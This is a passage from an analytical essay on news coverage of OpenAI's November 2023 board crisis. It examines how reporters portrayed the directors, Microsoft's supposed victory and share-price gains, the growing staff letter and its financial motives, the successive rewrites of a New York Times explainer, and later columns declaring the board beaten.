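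Shear's first post in the job contradicts most of these headlines, which portray him as an eccentric worrier picked by a worried board. In it he publicly criticised the board that had appointed him, calling the handling of Altman's removal very bad. He also promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days and said he might push for "significant governance changes". Henshall's (2023) Time profile, *Who Is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's New CEO*, is well balanced, reporting both his fears about AI and that he "appears to be taking a business-led approach". After the deal, Shear wrote that he was "glad to have been a part of the solution". Fortune (2023) reported that he changed his X profile to "Interim ex-CEO of OpenAI".

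### Who spoke, and who let others speak

| Person | Own public words during the five days | Who else described them |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Affectionate posts about colleagues, in Oman Observer and Oreskovic, with no answer to the accusation | Graham, Schmidt, investors, a former Y Combinator founder |
| Sutskever | Leaked remarks to staff, then the post of regret | Musk and unnamed insiders |
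| Toner | "And now, we all get some sleep", once the deal was done, in Today in the Markets | Ding and Ord |
| McCauley | None that Goswami and Capoot could find | Ord and an unnamed colleague |
| D'Angelo | One reposted defence, in Fox Business | Former colleagues, and Altman in 2017 |
| Murati | A heart emoji and a slogan about OpenAI's people, in Oreskovic and in Hinchliffe and Abrams | Nadella and OpenAI staff |
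| Shear | Long posts on taking the job and after leaving it | Journalists reading his old posts |

Altman did not explain himself either. The Post couldn't reach him, and he didn't address in his posts that week whether he had misled the directors. Hagy noticed that he was "revealing little except confidence in his vision" and treated this as composure. When the directors said little, Musk publicly called on one of them to "say something". The difference in treatment is partly fair, since accusers owe an explanation before the people they accuse do. But a profile writer could have noted that neither side had addressed the question.

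There are reasons besides the directors' lack of admirers to think the portraits were unfair to them. Writers described Sutskever in the language of crime reports, with words such as "ringleader" and "mastermind", for a vote that the bylaws allowed. They treated fear of AI as ideology in the directors and as personality in Altman. AFP could have found a critic of Altman, since Newcomer and The Nation raised doubts about him with the same board statement and a few days' work.

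In the reporters' defense, the directors gave them almost nothing to use. Fox Business asked all of them for comment and got no immediate reply. CNBC heard nothing from McCauley, D'Angelo or Toner. Neither investors nor staff could explain to Today in the Markets how the board had become so small. A reporter on deadline with no other material on McCauley would naturally turn to her employers and affiliations.

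That defence justifies the thinness of the portraits, almost completely in McCauley's case. It doesn't justify "exploiting" or "AI extremists", which writers chose themselves, or the failure to seek out people like Ord, who had been publicly defending the directors since Sunday.

A later article suggests that their silence hurt how the press portrayed them. In 2024, the year Toner gave a long podcast interview about the board's reasons, Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* called her and McCauley "the first victims of Sam Altman's return to power". It described Toner's motives in the words of her resignation post. McCauley had "said even less at the time", so the article relied on her ties to effective altruism.

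## Business reporting on Microsoft and news of the staff letter

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI's employees had a vote on the board. On Friday, reporters wrote about how little both had known about the firing in advance. By Monday afternoon, reporters were calling Microsoft the winner and writing that the employees could empty the company by quitting, although the directors still had every formal power they had used to fire Altman.

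### One minute or twenty

Axios reported, citing one unnamed person, that Microsoft learned of the firing only a minute before the public. A second Axios story, *Microsoft is a key investor in OpenAI* (2023), used "blindsided" in its headline. The one-minute figure may be wrong, because in December Singh (2023), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella, the biggest OpenAI investor, was blindsided*, relayed an account from The New Yorker that Nadella had 20 minutes' notice. If that is right, he heard at about 12:08 p.m. in San Francisco, before Sutskever had texted Brockman, the chair of OpenAI's board. Both figures could be true if Axios' source worked further down the company, but either way Microsoft had no time to object.

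The first reports of Nadella's anger came from an unnamed person. Bloomberg reported that he was furious, and Windows Central used the word in its headline, *Satya Nadella 'furious' with blindside ousting of Sam Altman*. Microsoft was calm in public on Friday. Fortune (2023) quoted the company's assurance that it had "a long-term agreement with OpenAI" and full access to what it needed.

By Monday evening Nadella was complaining openly. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* (Jones, 2023) quotes him in its headline as saying "Surprises are bad" and says he "vows" changes to how OpenAI was governed. "Vows" is a strong word, because Microsoft was a minority investor without a board seat and could only ask for changes that the directors alone could make.

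Microsoft had also agreed to this arrangement when it invested. Kahn (2023), in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*, mentioned that some people blamed Nadella for letting Microsoft become so dependent on a start-up without securing a board seat. That criticism fit poorly with the portrayal of Microsoft as a wronged partner, and by Monday most coverage of Nadella was admiring.

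### Pressure to bring Altman back

On Saturday, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft and Thrive Capital were pressing the board to reinstate Altman. The Information reported that two other investors, Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global, were also working to have him reinstated. Kahn's article, which Fortune published early on Sunday, gave the fullest explanation of why the directors might have to listen.

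He began with OpenAI's need for cash. Its high valuation came from employees and earlier investors selling their stakes, which raised no money for the company. Only Microsoft had given OpenAI significant cash and resources directly, and it had yet to pay most of the money it had promised. According to documents Fortune had seen, OpenAI lost $540 million in 2022 on revenue of less than $30 million. Revenue had since risen to a reported $80 million a month, but nobody outside the company knew its costs. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft's data centres and couldn't easily move because chips were scarce. Nadella could therefore threaten to cut off the computing power and withhold the next payment. OpenAI might have a legal claim, but the damage would be done long before the case reached court.

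Kahn was writing about what Nadella could do, and no outlet seems to have reported that he made such a threat. Microsoft had built OpenAI's models into its office software and sold access to them through its cloud business, so cutting off OpenAI would have been expensive for Microsoft and hurt its customers. Kahn suggested that Microsoft could switch to another AI company's models in the longer term, but that would not have helped it that weekend.

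He concluded that Altman had in effect handed control to Microsoft when he took its first $1 billion in 2019, whatever the legal documents provided. But the board's formal control evidently still mattered. Within hours, on Sunday evening, the directors refused to resign and appointed Shear, although Microsoft and most of the other big investors wanted Altman back.

The investors also talked about going to court. The Irish Times, in a report from the Financial Times, quoted someone at a venture fund who said legal action "could come as soon as tomorrow" but not what form it would take. A Fortune headline that Monday described OpenAI's venture capital investors as "keeping legal action on the table". In Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson quoted OpenAI's written warning to investors about profits, which The Irish Times did not mention.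 A suit might have failed, but an unnamed investor could put pressure on the directors just by telling a reporter that one was possible.

### How the hiring became a masterstroke

Nadella (2023), in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, announced Altman's hiring just before midnight Pacific on Sunday. He opened by reassuring customers that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI. Less than an hour later, Robison (2023), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, reported the hiring as done, which was a fair reading of Nadella's statement.

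The headlines became more excited as Monday went on. The Stack, a business technology site, had "Nadella pounces". Windows Central's headline, *Microsoft has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees*, continued with "Redmonds (not so) quiet coup", referring to the town where Microsoft has its headquarters. TechCentral, a South African site, ran an agency report as *Against the odds, Microsoft emerges as the big winner* (2023). Semafor had published *How Satya Nadella won* (2023) by 10:33 a.m. Pacific, less than eleven hours after Nadella's post. Its writer said Nadella appeared to have played "a game of corporate chess to perfection".

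Other reports used a poker comparison from Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, who called the hiring a "World Series of Poker move for the ages". Fortune used the last part of the phrase in the headline of *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft* (Jones, 2023). A CNBC newsletter, republished by NBC Boston, also quoted Ives as saying that OpenAI's board had been "at the kids poker table". Ives had a stake in presenting the hiring as good for Microsoft, because he was already telling investors that its shares, then trading at about $378, would reach $425. CNN (2023) reported that he kept that target after the hiring.

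Observers had good reason to admire the move. Ives pointed out that on Friday Altman could have gone to Google, Amazon or Apple. By Monday Altman had said he would join Microsoft, and Nadella could tell interviewers that he would back him there or at OpenAI. The San Juan Daily Star, in a column headed "The Winners and Losers of OpenAI's Wild Weekend", said that nobody's weekend "had a bigger turnaround".

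But writers described Microsoft's hiring from OpenAI as complete when it had barely begun. *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, from the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, appeared while most of that team still worked at OpenAI. CNN wrote that Microsoft's hiring of Altman "ended days of speculation" that he could return to OpenAI, but he agreed to return the next night and never took the Microsoft job.

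On Monday, writers called Nadella the winner because Altman was going to join Microsoft. By the weekend, journalists still called him the winner, although Altman had returned to OpenAI. On 25 November the Chinese business site Caixin republished The Wall Street Journal's *The Biggest Winner in the OpenAI Fiasco* (2023), which opens with Nadella checking the cricket World Cup score between negotiations. One explanation is that he had arranged to benefit either way, which was true. Another is that journalists had decided he always comes out ahead and fitted the new facts to that view. The second explanation gets some support from how little writers revised their praise for a hiring that never happened.

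### What the share price shows

Many of these reports relied on Microsoft's share price. On Friday, Fortune wrote that the shares had "plunged" 1.7 per cent, wiping out nearly $47 billion. On Monday, Jones calculated that Microsoft had gained $63 billion since Friday's close, and her headline credited Nadella with the gain.

Closing prices show a more modest rise. Databoks, an Indonesian data site, gives $369.85 for Friday and $377.44 for Monday, a rise of 2.05 per cent. CNN gives the previous record as $376.17. Friday's fall of 1.7 per cent implies a Thursday close of about $376, so the record was almost certainly set that Thursday, the day before the firing. The shares therefore rose by $1.27, or about 0.3 per cent, from Thursday to Monday.

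At these prices, and using Jones's figure of 7.429 billion shares, Microsoft lost about $47 billion in market value on Friday and gained about $56 billion on Monday, somewhat less than Jones had calculated at midday. The net gain was about $9 billion for a company worth $2.8 trillion. Measuring from Friday's close gives Nadella too much credit, because most of Monday's rise only reversed Friday's fall.

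The rest of the market also rose on Monday, with the S&P 500 up 0.7 per cent and the Nasdaq up 1.1 per cent, according to Quartz's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 11/20/2023* (2023). If Microsoft had risen only as much as the Nasdaq, it would have closed just under $374, so roughly $26 billion of its gain went beyond the general rise. This figure is rough because Microsoft is big enough to move the index. The chipmaker Nvidia, which hired no one from OpenAI, rose 2.3 per cent that day, slightly more than Microsoft.

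Newser's headline, *Altman Hire Lifts Microsoft 2.1%*, is more definite than the AP text below it, which reports that stocks turned decisively upwards in the afternoon when bond yields fell after an auction of US government debt. Altman probably contributed more to Microsoft's rise than the AP's account suggests, since Jones reported the shares already at $378 around midday. But the price doesn't show which part of the news investors liked. They may have been glad to have Altman at Microsoft, relieved that he wasn't going to Google, or hopeful that he would return to OpenAI.

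Microsoft's share price supports a limited version of what reporters wrote. Investors thought that the firing was slightly bad for Microsoft and that the harm was gone by Monday. The price doesn't support the claim that hiring Altman was worth $63 billion. It also has no bearing on whether OpenAI's directors would give in, because they were responsible for a charity and had no reason to care about the price of Microsoft's shares.

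### Doubts about the hiring

Fortune also published some of the best sceptical reporting that Monday. In *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, published at 8:39 a.m. Pacific, Shontell (2023) wrote that the hiring was "not a total win" for Microsoft. Microsoft might still owe OpenAI billions under existing contracts while paying to build a second research organisation from nothing. If Altman's supporters left OpenAI, it might be unable to supply the models Microsoft had paid for, and Microsoft would lose some of its investment. Shontell doubted that the matter was settled, because too many rich people stood to lose. Venture capitalists who might have backed a new company led by Altman couldn't invest in a department of Microsoft.

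Jones repeated the point about costs in the last paragraph of her article on the $63 billion, well below the poker comparison. The CNBC newsletter, republished by NBC Philadelphia, quoted one researcher who called the hiring "damage control", then dismissed this with "investors begged to differ". The researcher's description was at least as accurate as "masterstroke". Between Friday and Monday, Microsoft went from having a partner run by a man Nadella trusted to having a disordered partner with a new chief executive he did not yet know well, and a research team that existed only on paper.

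A few outlets also warned that Altman might never start work at Microsoft. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* added in an update at 11:33 a.m. Pacific on Monday that the move "may not yet be a done deal", citing The Verge. Fast Company Middle East's *Why Microsoft looks like the real winner in the OpenAI drama* qualified its headline with "for the moment at least" and said its account was current as of Monday morning. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that investors were still trying to return Altman to OpenAI and that Microsoft had signalled it would not object.

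Reporters wrote much less about competition law, though Microsoft, worth $2.8 trillion, was offering to hire nearly all the staff of the leading AI start-up. Hiring them without buying OpenAI might have avoided a merger review, and Engadget mentioned the suggestion that Nadella had in effect acquired the company "for free". On 22 November Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft would get "much more of a foothold" in OpenAI's decisions, in an article whose web address includes the word "antitrust". In December, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began a preliminary inquiry into the partnership, and Bloomberg reported that the US Federal Trade Commission was also examining it.

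### What the staff letter demanded

The employees published their letter early on Monday, a few hours after Nadella's post. They wrote that the directors had undermined the company and its mission, lacked the competence to oversee it and had negotiated in bad faith. They demanded the directors' resignations, the return of Altman and Brockman, and two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd" in the text Engadget quotes. Hurd, a former Republican congressman, had been on OpenAI's board until earlier that year. Taylor became chair under Tuesday's agreement, but Hurd did not rejoin the board.

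The threat was less definite than many reports suggested. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and, two sentences later, that they would take this step "imminently" unless the directors gave in. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* described them as "ready to walk off the job". Milmo and Montgomery, in The Guardian, came closer to the letter's wording with "might walk out". The signatories could make the threat because, according to the letter, Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees". Reporters were describing Microsoft as the winner, and its assurance made leaving look easy.

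Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes the letter's most damaging accusation, that the directors had told OpenAI's managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This is a stronger version of Toner's remark than the one The New York Times reported the next day, since it uses "would" instead of "could" and attributes one director's words to the whole board.

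Very few of the signatories can have heard the remark themselves, so their signatures are evidence of how it sounded to people whose jobs depended on the company, not of what Toner said. But the letter gave newsrooms on deadline an on-the-record accusation backed by most of the staff, and the directors did not publicly reply.

### From 505 signatures to 747

Kara Swisher posted a copy of the letter early on Monday and counted 505 signatures out of 700 employees. VentureBeat, a technology news site, gave both her total of 700 employees and a total of 770 in the same article. Higher signature counts followed through the day, mostly from unnamed people. Maginative kept a running tally in *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. It gave no time zone, but its times match Engadget's only if they are Eastern, so the table lists them as Eastern. Quinn (2023)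 relayed the Times' figure on Newser in *700 of OpenAI's 770 Employees Threaten to Quit*, and ABC gave its own on Tuesday in Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023).

| Pacific time | Signatures | Total staff given | Outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 20 Nov, early morning | 505 | 700 | Swisher, in VentureBeat |
| Mon, 8:39 a.m. | Over 500 | About 700 | Shontell |
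| Mon, 8:45 a.m. | More than 650 | Not recorded | Maginative |
| Mon, 11:33 a.m. | More than 700 | About 770 | Bloomberg, in Engadget |
| Mon, 12:41 p.m. | More than 700 | 770 | The New York Times, in Quinn |
| Mon, 3:58 p.m. | More than 737 | Not recorded | Maginative |
| Mon, end of day | 747 | 770 | The Irish Times |
| Tue 21 Nov | At least 725 | About 770 | Good Morning America |

The signature counts agree well enough to trust. The small contradictions, such as Tuesday's figure being lower than Monday's, come from outlets printing out-of-date numbers. Differences in the reported total number of staff mattered more. Swisher's 505 signatures were 72 per cent of a company of 700 employees, but 66 per cent of one with 770. Milmo and Montgomery wrote that the signatories were "nearly all of OpenAI's 700 employees", which is roughly the right proportion of the wrong total.

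Readers could not check the final figures. Silicon Republic, an Irish technology site, noted that the published letter had 599 signatures when news outlets were already reporting about 700. A report in the Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper, attributed its figure of more than 700 to one person familiar with the matter. But nobody seems to have disputed the figure of 747, and the directors, who could presumably see who had signed, had good reason to correct a false number.

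### Why so many signed

Most of the reporting relied on the letter to explain why employees had signed it. They were angry at the board's conduct and loyal to Altman and Brockman, and several posted that "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a slogan Engadget put under its headline. Fear that the company would collapse was another plausible motive. By Monday OpenAI had its third chief executive in four days, and The Irish Times reported that its customers were approaching rivals such as Anthropic and Cohere.

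Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, which the business press had reported before the letter existed. On Saturday The Information published "OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing", about the tender offer due to close as soon as the following month. Three former employees who had planned to sell said they no longer expected the sale to happen, or at least not at that price. That night The Information added that the tender offer "appeared safe" as staff worked to bring Altman and Brockman back. Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) relayed the first version, and outlets including the Malaysian newspaper The Star ran it.

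On Sunday morning, about a day before the letter, Kahn wrote that investors were threatening to pull out of the tender offer, which might give many employees an incentive to leave, "or at least threaten to do so", unless Altman returned. This was the most accurate forecast in the coverage of these days, and he reached it by asking who would lose money. On Monday Shontell called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman and wrote that employees had a lot to lose. Jones wrote that it was "effectively dead on arrival", and The San Juan Daily Star's columnist thought it might fall apart. SemiAnalysis went furthest, calling the employees' stakes "now worthless".

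General reports of the letter were less likely to mention the money. Neither Engadget nor The Irish Times mentioned the tender offer, although the latter's article was fairly long and reported the investors' legal threats. Their readers would have seen employees risking their livelihoods for a leader they admired, while Shontell's readers would have seen the same employees protecting a payout that depended on him. Both descriptions were true, but readers who knew about the money had a better chance of understanding the letter.

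After Altman's return, *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark, The Information) reported that the sale was back on track and that investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more. Divided equally among 770 employees, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each. The actual amounts would have been very unequal, since former employees and other investors could sell too, and recent hires probably had little stock to sell.

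Later reporting made the financial motive explicit. Business Insider spoke to current and former employees, and DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* relayed their comments. One said Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars" were at stake. A former employee described the threat as "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". According to Wccftech, a technology site covering the same report, most of the staff had not wanted to work for Microsoft, and some said they had felt pressure to sign.

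The claim about pressure is believable because the letter listed names, though it comes from a few anonymous people speaking after the threat had succeeded, when it was easy to call it a bluff. An employee could stay off the list unnoticed when 505 people had signed, but once 747 of 770 had signed, only 23 were missing, and Altman might soon be their boss again. The later signatures are therefore weaker evidence of enthusiasm than the early ones, though reporters treated the rising count as a sign of growing anger.

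Shontell also wrote that she understood one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the letter, a detail hardly anyone seems to have followed up. She named neither the firm nor her source, so the claim needs caution. If it is true, the staff anger and investor pressure that some outlets reported as separate forces partly overlapped.

The money also makes the threat harder to judge. Employees who cared mainly about the tender offer had little to gain by quitting, because the sale would then almost certainly collapse. If most of the staff felt that way, the directors were right to doubt the threat. But the employees could find work elsewhere. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) described a "feeding frenzy" led by Nadella and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, who offered to match OpenAI researchers' pay. SemiAnalysis predicted that Microsoft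 would give long-serving staff packages of more than $10 million to replace what they had lost. If the employees expected anything like that, leaving would have cost them much less.

### What moved the directors

By the end of Monday, 747 people had signed the letter, but The Irish Times, citing one person with direct knowledge of the negotiations, reported that the board "remained resolute" and was prepared to test whether employees would really quit. The agreement to reinstate Altman came about a day later. The number of signatures had barely changed by then, so it can't explain the board's reversal.

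The employees did not get everything they had demanded, since Tuesday's compromise kept D'Angelo on the board and Altman off it. MacLellan (2023), writing in Fortune on Tuesday morning, described directors "massively bungling" the firing. They had lost control of events, but the terms they obtained suggest they probably still had some bargaining power.

The order of events suggests that the employees mattered more than the investors did on their own. Microsoft, Thrive and Sequoia had pressed for Altman's return since Saturday without success, but the directors gave in less than two days after the letter. Without the staff, OpenAI would still have had a board and a contract with Microsoft, but almost nobody to build anything. Later testimony that the company would have collapsed suggests that this danger was real.

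That argument rests mostly on timing, and Microsoft's role can't be separated from the employees'. Nadella's job offer gave the employees somewhere to go together, and their threat to leave made the offer frightening to the board. Headlines that credited him alone ignored the people who would have had to resign. Reports of a staff revolt also missed the investors' role if they didn't mention the tender offer, since investors could withdraw the money. On Monday night, only the people in the talks knew how close the directors were to settling. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, told staff in a memo only that the discussions would resume "when everyone's had a little more sleep".

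## Article revisions and columns: when the board was declared beaten

News outlets and columnists declared at several points that the board had lost and that Altman, Microsoft or the investors had won. Some outlets hinted at this on Saturday, the day after the firing. By Monday morning several had declared that Microsoft had won and that Altman had left OpenAI for good. On Wednesday, after he had returned, columnists again declared the board beaten, and many of them thought an idea had been beaten too.

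### Talks, an impasse and a refusal

The Verge reported on Saturday afternoon that the directors were talking to Altman about returning. Reuters relayed this in a one-sentence story, *OpenAI board in discussions with Sam Altman to return as CEO* (Kaur, 2023). A Wisconsin radio station's copy is timestamped 4:57 p.m., which would be 2:57 p.m. in San Francisco, a little over a day after the board statement.

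Kaur claimed only that talks were under way. But a board that has fired someone for not being candid doesn't normally discuss rehiring him the next day, so readers could reasonably guess that the directors were in trouble. That guess looked safe by that night, when OpenAI's managers were telling staff they were optimistic.

The reports changed direction on Sunday. At 1:24 p.m. Pacific, Bloomberg's *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023) reported that the two sides were stuck over Altman's new role and the make-up of the board. That evening Sutskever told staff that the directors stood by their decision. Distraught employees "streamed out" of the headquarters afterwards, according to The Information, as cited in a Reuters story on GDN Online, a Bahraini news site.

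*OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023), stamped 8:55 p.m. Pacific, announces Altman's replacement in its headline and opening sentence. But its photo caption still has Murati "planning to rehire" Altman and Brockman, and its web address contains the same claim. Editors usually set an article's address when they first publish it and rewrite the headline later, so the page probably began as a report that Altman was coming back. That report may have been right about Murati's plans, since she did want him reinstated, but she lost the power to do it.

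The board's position was strongest on Sunday night, after the directors had refused to reinstate Altman despite two days of pressure from investors, managers and Microsoft. A columnist writing that night could have argued that a charity's trustees had stood up to people with billions of dollars at stake. Hardly anyone seems to have done so, partly because Microsoft announced, about three hours after Robison's time stamp, that it would hire Altman.

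Engadget's *Sam Altman will not be returning to OpenAI* (2023) still has that headline, though its editors extended the text on Monday to cover the staff letter. The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex-CEO of OpenAI* (2023) said, as CNN did, that speculation about his return was over. All three outlets had good sources for what the directors had decided, but they wrongly predicted from it that Altman would not return. The headline "Board refuses to take Altman back" would have been just as newsworthy and would still be accurate.

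### Microsoft's victory, declared a day and a half early

On Monday morning, the Reuters story *Microsoft emerges as clear winner from OpenAI turmoil with Altman on board* (Soni, 2023) called Microsoft "the big winner" in its opening sentence. Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery that the weekend was "quite obviously, a phenomenal outcome for Microsoft". He admitted in his first line that he had written several versions of the article as events changed.

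Semafor made the fullest case for this early version of the verdict that the board had lost, at 10:33 a.m. Pacific. It argued that Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and knew how it worked, while OpenAI's contract barred it from moving to another big cloud company. It also argued that OpenAI couldn't hold on to its staff, because California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and that new investors would avoid a company whose board had put its mission ahead of investors' money. Semafor concluded that OpenAI had "nowhere to go" and would face a huge exodus almost at once, and that Microsoft had most likely acquired an $80 billion company "for basically nothing".

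Most of the argument about leverage was sound, but the conclusion failed because it left out the possibility that the directors could still give in. Altman's return was the obvious way to stop the exodus, and the staff letter had asked for it that morning. The writer also stated as fact that "the whole point" of the dismissal was that Altman had been commercialising AI too quickly, although Shear had denied this more than nine hours earlier.

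Shontell, also writing on Monday morning, noticed that the saga only "seemed to wrap" with Microsoft's announcement.

| Pacific time | Reported state of affairs | Source | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sat 18 Nov, about 2:57 p.m. | The board is in talks to bring Altman back | Kaur | The talks stalled |
| Sun 19 Nov, 1:24 p.m. | The talks are at an impasse | Chang and colleagues | The board chose Shear that evening |
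| Sun, 8:55 p.m. | Shear takes over and Altman will not return | Robison | Altman returned two days later |
| Mon 20 Nov, 8:39 a.m. | The saga is far from over | Shontell | Events bore this out |
| Mon, 10:33 a.m. | Microsoft has won and OpenAI's staff will leave | Semafor | The staff stayed |

Semafor declared the board beaten about a day and a half before the directors reached a deal. The claim was defensible, since a board can lose its company while keeping its seats. But between Monday and Wednesday, writers' explanation for the defeat changed from the directors' refusal to yield to their decision to do so.

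### One article, changed 17 times

The New York Times rewrote its explainer on the affair, *What Just Happened in the World of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), as events changed. News Sniffer, a website that saves successive versions of news articles, counted 17 changes. The article's web address gives the date as Sunday 19 November, but the early saved versions open by describing how different the industry looks "on Monday".

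Many of the changes were tiny. Versions saved on Monday are 32 minutes apart, which may reflect how often the site saving them checked the page. In one, The New York Times added that many employees, including Murati, had posted in support of Altman. In the next, the paper corrected a sentence that said Nadella had hired Altman to lead "research times" instead of a research team. The large rewrite came when Altman was back, between the tenth and eleventh saved versions, which are a day apart.

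| | Monday 20 November | After the return |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | "What Just Happened in the World of Artificial Intelligence?" | The same, without "Just" |
| Stated cause | A dispute with Sutskever over AI's risks and his smaller role, the board's complaints about candour and transparency, and Shear's denial of a specific safety dispute | A dispute with Sutskever over AI's risks, and the board's complaint about candour |
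| Microsoft's role | Leads the campaign to reinstate Altman, then hires him, in an apparent "rupture" with OpenAI | Presses for reinstatement with other investors and offers Altman a job |
| Outcome | OpenAI refuses to reinstate Altman and Microsoft hires him "in the end" | The twists "culminated" in his reinstatement and promises to overhaul how OpenAI is run |

The headline changed the least. Editors had already removed "Just" from it by the last version saved before Altman's return, which still ended with him at Microsoft. By then they had also put the opening into the past tense and dropped the "rupture" between the two companies. They seem to have considered Monday's ending settled when Tuesday's agreement overturned it.

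The writers became more careful about Microsoft. On Monday they wrote that Nadella "swooped in to announce he had hired Mr. Altman". In the later text, including the copy kept by the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, he announced that he "intended to hire" him. The later wording is more accurate, since Altman never took up the job. The writers had presented the deal as the outcome on Monday, but later described it as one step toward Altman's return, which they credited to a campaign by "his allies, employees and investors".

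The changes to the stated cause did more harm. On Monday the Times wrote that details were "still emerging" and gave mixed evidence. It mentioned Sutskever's alarm about AI, his reduced role and Shear's denial, and quoted a memo that blamed Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" for undermining the board's "ability to effectively supervise the company".

In the rewritten article, The New York Times kept Sutskever's alarm and the short quotation about candour but cut the rest, along with its warning that details were still emerging. The article now described a safety dispute and left the remark about candour unexplained. A reader on Wednesday therefore had less reason to doubt the safety storyline than a reader on Monday, although the article had added no new evidence for it.

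The most important cut was the memo's wording, which the Times printed on 20 November and then removed. The memo was almost certainly the one all four directors had signed on Sunday night, and it gave a fuller complaint than anything they had said publicly. When Toner resigned on 29 November, she explained the firing in nearly the same words.

The cuts may have been innocent. An explainer has to be short, this one had to cover Altman's return, and by Tuesday the newspaper had published a separate, longer article on the board's feuds. The saved versions show what editors changed but not why, so they are not evidence that anyone wanted to help Altman. Still, the editors had to choose what to cut, and they kept the explanation that best fitted a broad closing paragraph about "doomers" and their opponents.

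The Times's account of the outcome was also incomplete. It listed Sutskever, Toner and McCauley as the departing directors but left out Altman and Brockman, who had been directors until the previous Friday, and didn't mention that the two had failed to get their seats back. Monday's versions included Shear's promise of an independent investigation, but the later ones mentioned neither that promise nor the inquiry Altman had agreed to.

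The editors did explain D'Angelo's odd position better than most. He had voted to remove Altman and then, according to two people in touch with the board, led the talks to bring him back. One saved version also described Toner's and McCauley's links to effective altruism, but the Ohio copy doesn't.

News Sniffer recorded another change seven days after the previous version. The New York Times kept the same headline and the same account of the dispute with Sutskever in that version. The later versions did not mention that the article had once ended differently.

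### The morning after the return

On Tuesday night, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" and said the parties were still working out the details. By 10:40 p.m. Pacific, less than an hour later, The Information had reported that Altman and Brockman had given up their board seats and that Altman had accepted an internal investigation. So anyone who wrote a verdict on Wednesday could have known that the terms were mixed.

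Some news reports were restrained. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI brings back Sam Altman as CEO just days after his firing* (2023) described the end of "a short but chaotic power struggle" and named no winner in its opening. The Stack, which had written on Monday that Nadella "pounces", warned in its report on the latest ending that the new arrangements "may change overnight" and called the situation "borderline unreportable". This was a fair reaction, since the outlet had seen three apparent endings reversed.

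Others went straight back to naming winners. Meyer (2023) published *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* in Fortune at 8:31 a.m. Pacific on Wednesday, about ten and a half hours after the announcement. Meyer wrote that the saga had "come full circle", but mentioned in the article's second sentence that Altman faced an investigation.

The columns that followed combined several claims that need different evidence, so a writer could be right about one and wrong about another. Whether Altman won depends on his job and power afterward. Whether money won depends on what made the directors give way. Whether caution lost depends on why they had fired him and on what the company would do next.

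### "Team Capitalism won"

*A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now*, a New York Times column by Kevin Roose that the left-wing site Portside reposted, acknowledged that the affair could be described as a boardroom drama or a tug of war. But Roose thought it was "most importantly" a fight between two visions of AI. In one, AI is a powerful tool like the steam engine that will make businesses a great deal of money. In the other, it is more like an alien life form, a "leviathan" that people must restrain before it kills them. Roose wrote that "Team Capitalism won" and "Team Leviathan lost," and that the battle appeared to be over with Altman's return.

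Roose based his argument on OpenAI's history. People who feared AI had shaped the company in 2015, and they gave the charity power over the business because they thought it would protect the technology from market forces. By 2023, he argued, AI was a product with millions of users, and too much money was at stake for people who wanted to slow it down to stay in control for long. He thought the result was perhaps "inevitable". His column ended by saying that the utopians were in charge, followed by the words "Full speed ahead."

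The history is persuasive, but the column's argument depends on the vote having been about speed. If Toner, McCauley and Sutskever fired Altman because they couldn't trust what he told them, the firing wasn't a battle over how fast to build AI, even if all three feared it. Roose doesn't discuss Shear's denial, which had been public for two days, or the board's charge about candour.

D'Angelo also doesn't fit Roose's division into two teams. Roose wrote that the new directors were the kind of business leaders one would expect to oversee such a project, but one of the three was D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman. If the vote was an attack by Team Leviathan, one of the attackers was on the winning side's board. Roose also wrote that cautious directors in future would not have a veto or be able to shut the company down in an instant "the way the old board did". They might well be outvoted,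 but OpenAI had announced new directors but no new bylaws, and the board had the same legal power over the chief executive on Wednesday as it had the previous Friday.

### Columns on money and on the failed safeguard

Charlie Warzel, who had co-written The Atlantic's account of the rifts inside OpenAI, titled his column there "The Money Always Wins". He described Altman's return as a triumph for a "Bay Area operator and dealmaker" over the company's charter. His best point was that Microsoft had arranged to gain in either case. It would keep its access to the technology if Altman returned to OpenAI, and it could absorb the company's people if he didn't. Either result was also good for Altman.

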